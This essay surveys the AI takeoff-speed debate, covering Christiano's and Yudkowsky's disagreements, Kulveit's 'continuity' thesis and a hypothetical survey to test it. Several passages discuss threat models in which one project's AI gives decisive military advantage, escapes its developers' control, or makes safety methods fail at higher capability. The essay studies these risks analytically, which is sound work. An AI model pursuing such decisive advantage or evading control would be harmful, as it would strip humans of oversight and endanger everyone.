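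The calculation assumes the rival must reach the critical level by itself. If the leader sold the AI that speeds up research, or the rival stole it, both companies would speed up on the same day. The gap would then stay at four months of today's progress, which the rival could cover in 12 days. Whether a small lead becomes a large one therefore depends heavily on whether the leader keeps its best research AI to itself.

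Even 40 months of progress may not be decisive, because the rival might have more factories, more weapons or more time to prepare. Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that if an AGI would let its owner defeat everyone else, a rival could have gained a fairly large military advantage earlier, for less money, and used it first. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes every project can control its most powerful AI and none has a large technical lead. He points to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which stays ahead of competitors that invest billions. TSMC is a fair example of a lasting lead in a crowded industry, though its lead hasn't allowed it to overpower anyone.

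A person can expect smooth progress, years of warnings and one dominant project without contradiction. Another might expect a sudden jump but no dominant project, because the discovery leaks within a week. If they argue only about whether takeoff will be "fast", each may conclude that the other is wrong about who will end up in control.

### One disagreement or several

Kulveit thinks the separate disagreements have a common source. In *Continuity Assumptions*, he calls people's intuitions about whether the world is continuous one of the few "top principal components" of disagreement about AI safety. In statistics, a principal component is a single scale chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation in many answers.

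Kulveit suspects that these intuitions come from how people do mathematics rather than from facts about AI. The intuitions form over a lifetime of scientific reasoning, so a single new observation rarely changes them, and clever people can usually reinterpret it to fit. Someone who assumes a sharp boundary in one place also tends to assume others. They may think that systems either can or can't reason far beyond their training, and that AI is either too weak to help with safety research or strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit accepts that these beliefs don't have to go together, but says they are strongly correlated in practice.

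Yudkowsky's position fits this description well. He infers from the difference between humans and chimpanzees that general intelligence has a core. He thinks AI without this core will be useful only for some tasks, and that once somebody finds it, AI will quickly become useful for almost everything. If he is right, capability could jump, weaker AI would have little time to transform the economy, tests on weaker systems would be a poor guide to stronger ones, and whoever found the core first would have a large lead.

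But some of Yudkowsky's forecasts don't come only from his views about intelligence. He expects little economic effect before AGI partly because of regulators, which Astral Codex Ten classes as a "contingent" disagreement rather than a fundamental one about intelligence. His belief that a prototype could surprise the industry depends on a view about investors. In a follow-up to the 2021 conversation, he borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that there are valuable "secrets" that people could find out but few know. He says that Christiano's essay assumes AGI involves no such secrets, so that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anybody else had spent a hundred million. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about intelligence but think that investors search thoroughly and regulators act quickly.

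In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky also describes the dangerous machine in three ways, joined by "and/or". It might be the first AI to improve greatly with more computing power, the first to have the core of generality, or the first whose self-improvement sustains itself. He complains that readers often treat one of his scenarios as the basis of his whole view and think they have refuted him when they find a flaw in that scenario. If he really has several independent routes to his conclusion, it doesn't depend on any single question about intelligence.

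The comments on Kulveit's post also suggest that continuity isn't the whole disagreement. One commenter expects AI to go from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence over perhaps a year or two, which is continuous by Kulveit's definition. The commenter is still pessimistic, expecting the safety problems to be hard to solve and competition to prevent a pause. Kulveit answers that sensible developers could stop training near human level, perhaps because a small disaster had made them careful. Both have accepted a continuous rise by this point and are arguing about how companies behave.

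Kulveit's main example is also weaker than it looks. He says that Christiano and Yudkowsky made little progress between the 2018 essay and the 2021 debate despite years of discussion, but a commenter doubts that they discussed takeoff speeds at all in those years.

A survey could help decide between one cause and several. Suppose a researcher asks 200 people whether they expect a jump in capability and whether they expect safety methods to stop working on stronger AI. Half of them believe in a core of general intelligence. In that group, 80% answer yes to each question, but knowing someone's first answer doesn't help predict their second. In the other group, 20% answer yes to each question, and the two answers are again independent.

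In the whole sample, the two answers appear closely linked. 68 of the 100 people who expect a jump also expect safety methods to fail, compared with 32 of the 100 who don't. But among people who believe in a core, 80% expect safety methods to fail whether or not they expect a jump, and among the rest, 20% do either way. If the link disappears like this when researchers compare people who share a view of intelligence, a common cause is a good explanation. If it remains, people may be inferring one answer from the other, as the 2021 map of the debate suggests they sometimes should.

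The researcher would have to measure each person's picture of intelligence without asking about takeoff, or the result would be circular. Asking the same people again after new evidence appears would also help. If a finding about chip supplies changed only their forecasts about hardware and whatever depends on it, that would support the view that the questions are separate but linked. If a finding about how general abilities arise in AI changed nearly all their answers at once, that would support Kulveit's view. The survey should also record whose work people have read, since members of a small community may share answers simply because they learned them from the same writers.

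Kulveit bases his claim on years of experience with these debates, not on a survey. His explanation probably accounts for much of Yudkowsky's position, but it accounts less well for disagreements about regulators, investors and whether companies would stop in time.

### Why old arguments return

Even people who have separated the questions once often have to do it again, partly because they use the same words for different things. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what it would mean for things to begin to "feel crazy" four years before the end. Yudkowsky imagined people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right. Christiano meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. They also meant different things by "AGI tech". For Yudkowsky it was whatever would end the world if somebody scaled it up far enough, while Christiano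 thought it should at least include AI that automates AI research. "Recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion today.

New examples don't help much when each side can choose its own comparisons. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis". One side says takeoff will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because AI is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Calling AI an invention doesn't settle the question either, since computers took decades to become useful but nuclear bombs destroyed a city almost as soon as they existed. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the possible analogies contradicted one another and that people should reason about how AI works instead, but he and Christiano were still exchanging analogies eight years later.

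The dispute also continues because people plot progress on different graphs. Forecasters should plot AlphaGo's results against time to predict what will happen next year, and against effort to learn whether a new method changed the returns to effort. Kulveit notes that the jump is much smaller when the results are plotted against effort, so two forecasters can both correctly cite AlphaGo for different conclusions.

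The labels have also changed meaning as different people have adopted them. A gradual takeoff meant decades to Hanson but only years to Christiano. Astral Codex Ten remarks that Christiano is a gradualist only relative to other people in the debate. People also come to associate a label with other beliefs that its best-known holders happen to share. One reader of the Olympiad post, who had lost track of which models of AI had produced the original disagreement, recalled that people seemed to confuse a late AGI with a smooth takeoff because Christiano appeared to believe in both.

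New data usually bear on only some of the questions. Sarma and colleagues list three cruxes. The Olympiad result is relevant to two of them, the speed of capability gains and whether present methods are enough, but provides almost no evidence about the third, how fast the economy will absorb AGI. A survey showing that few firms use AI is relevant to the third but provides little evidence about the other two. If each side treats the latest result as settling the whole dispute, a gold medal appears to support Yudkowsky one month and slow adoption appears to support the gradualists the next, although the two results don't conflict.
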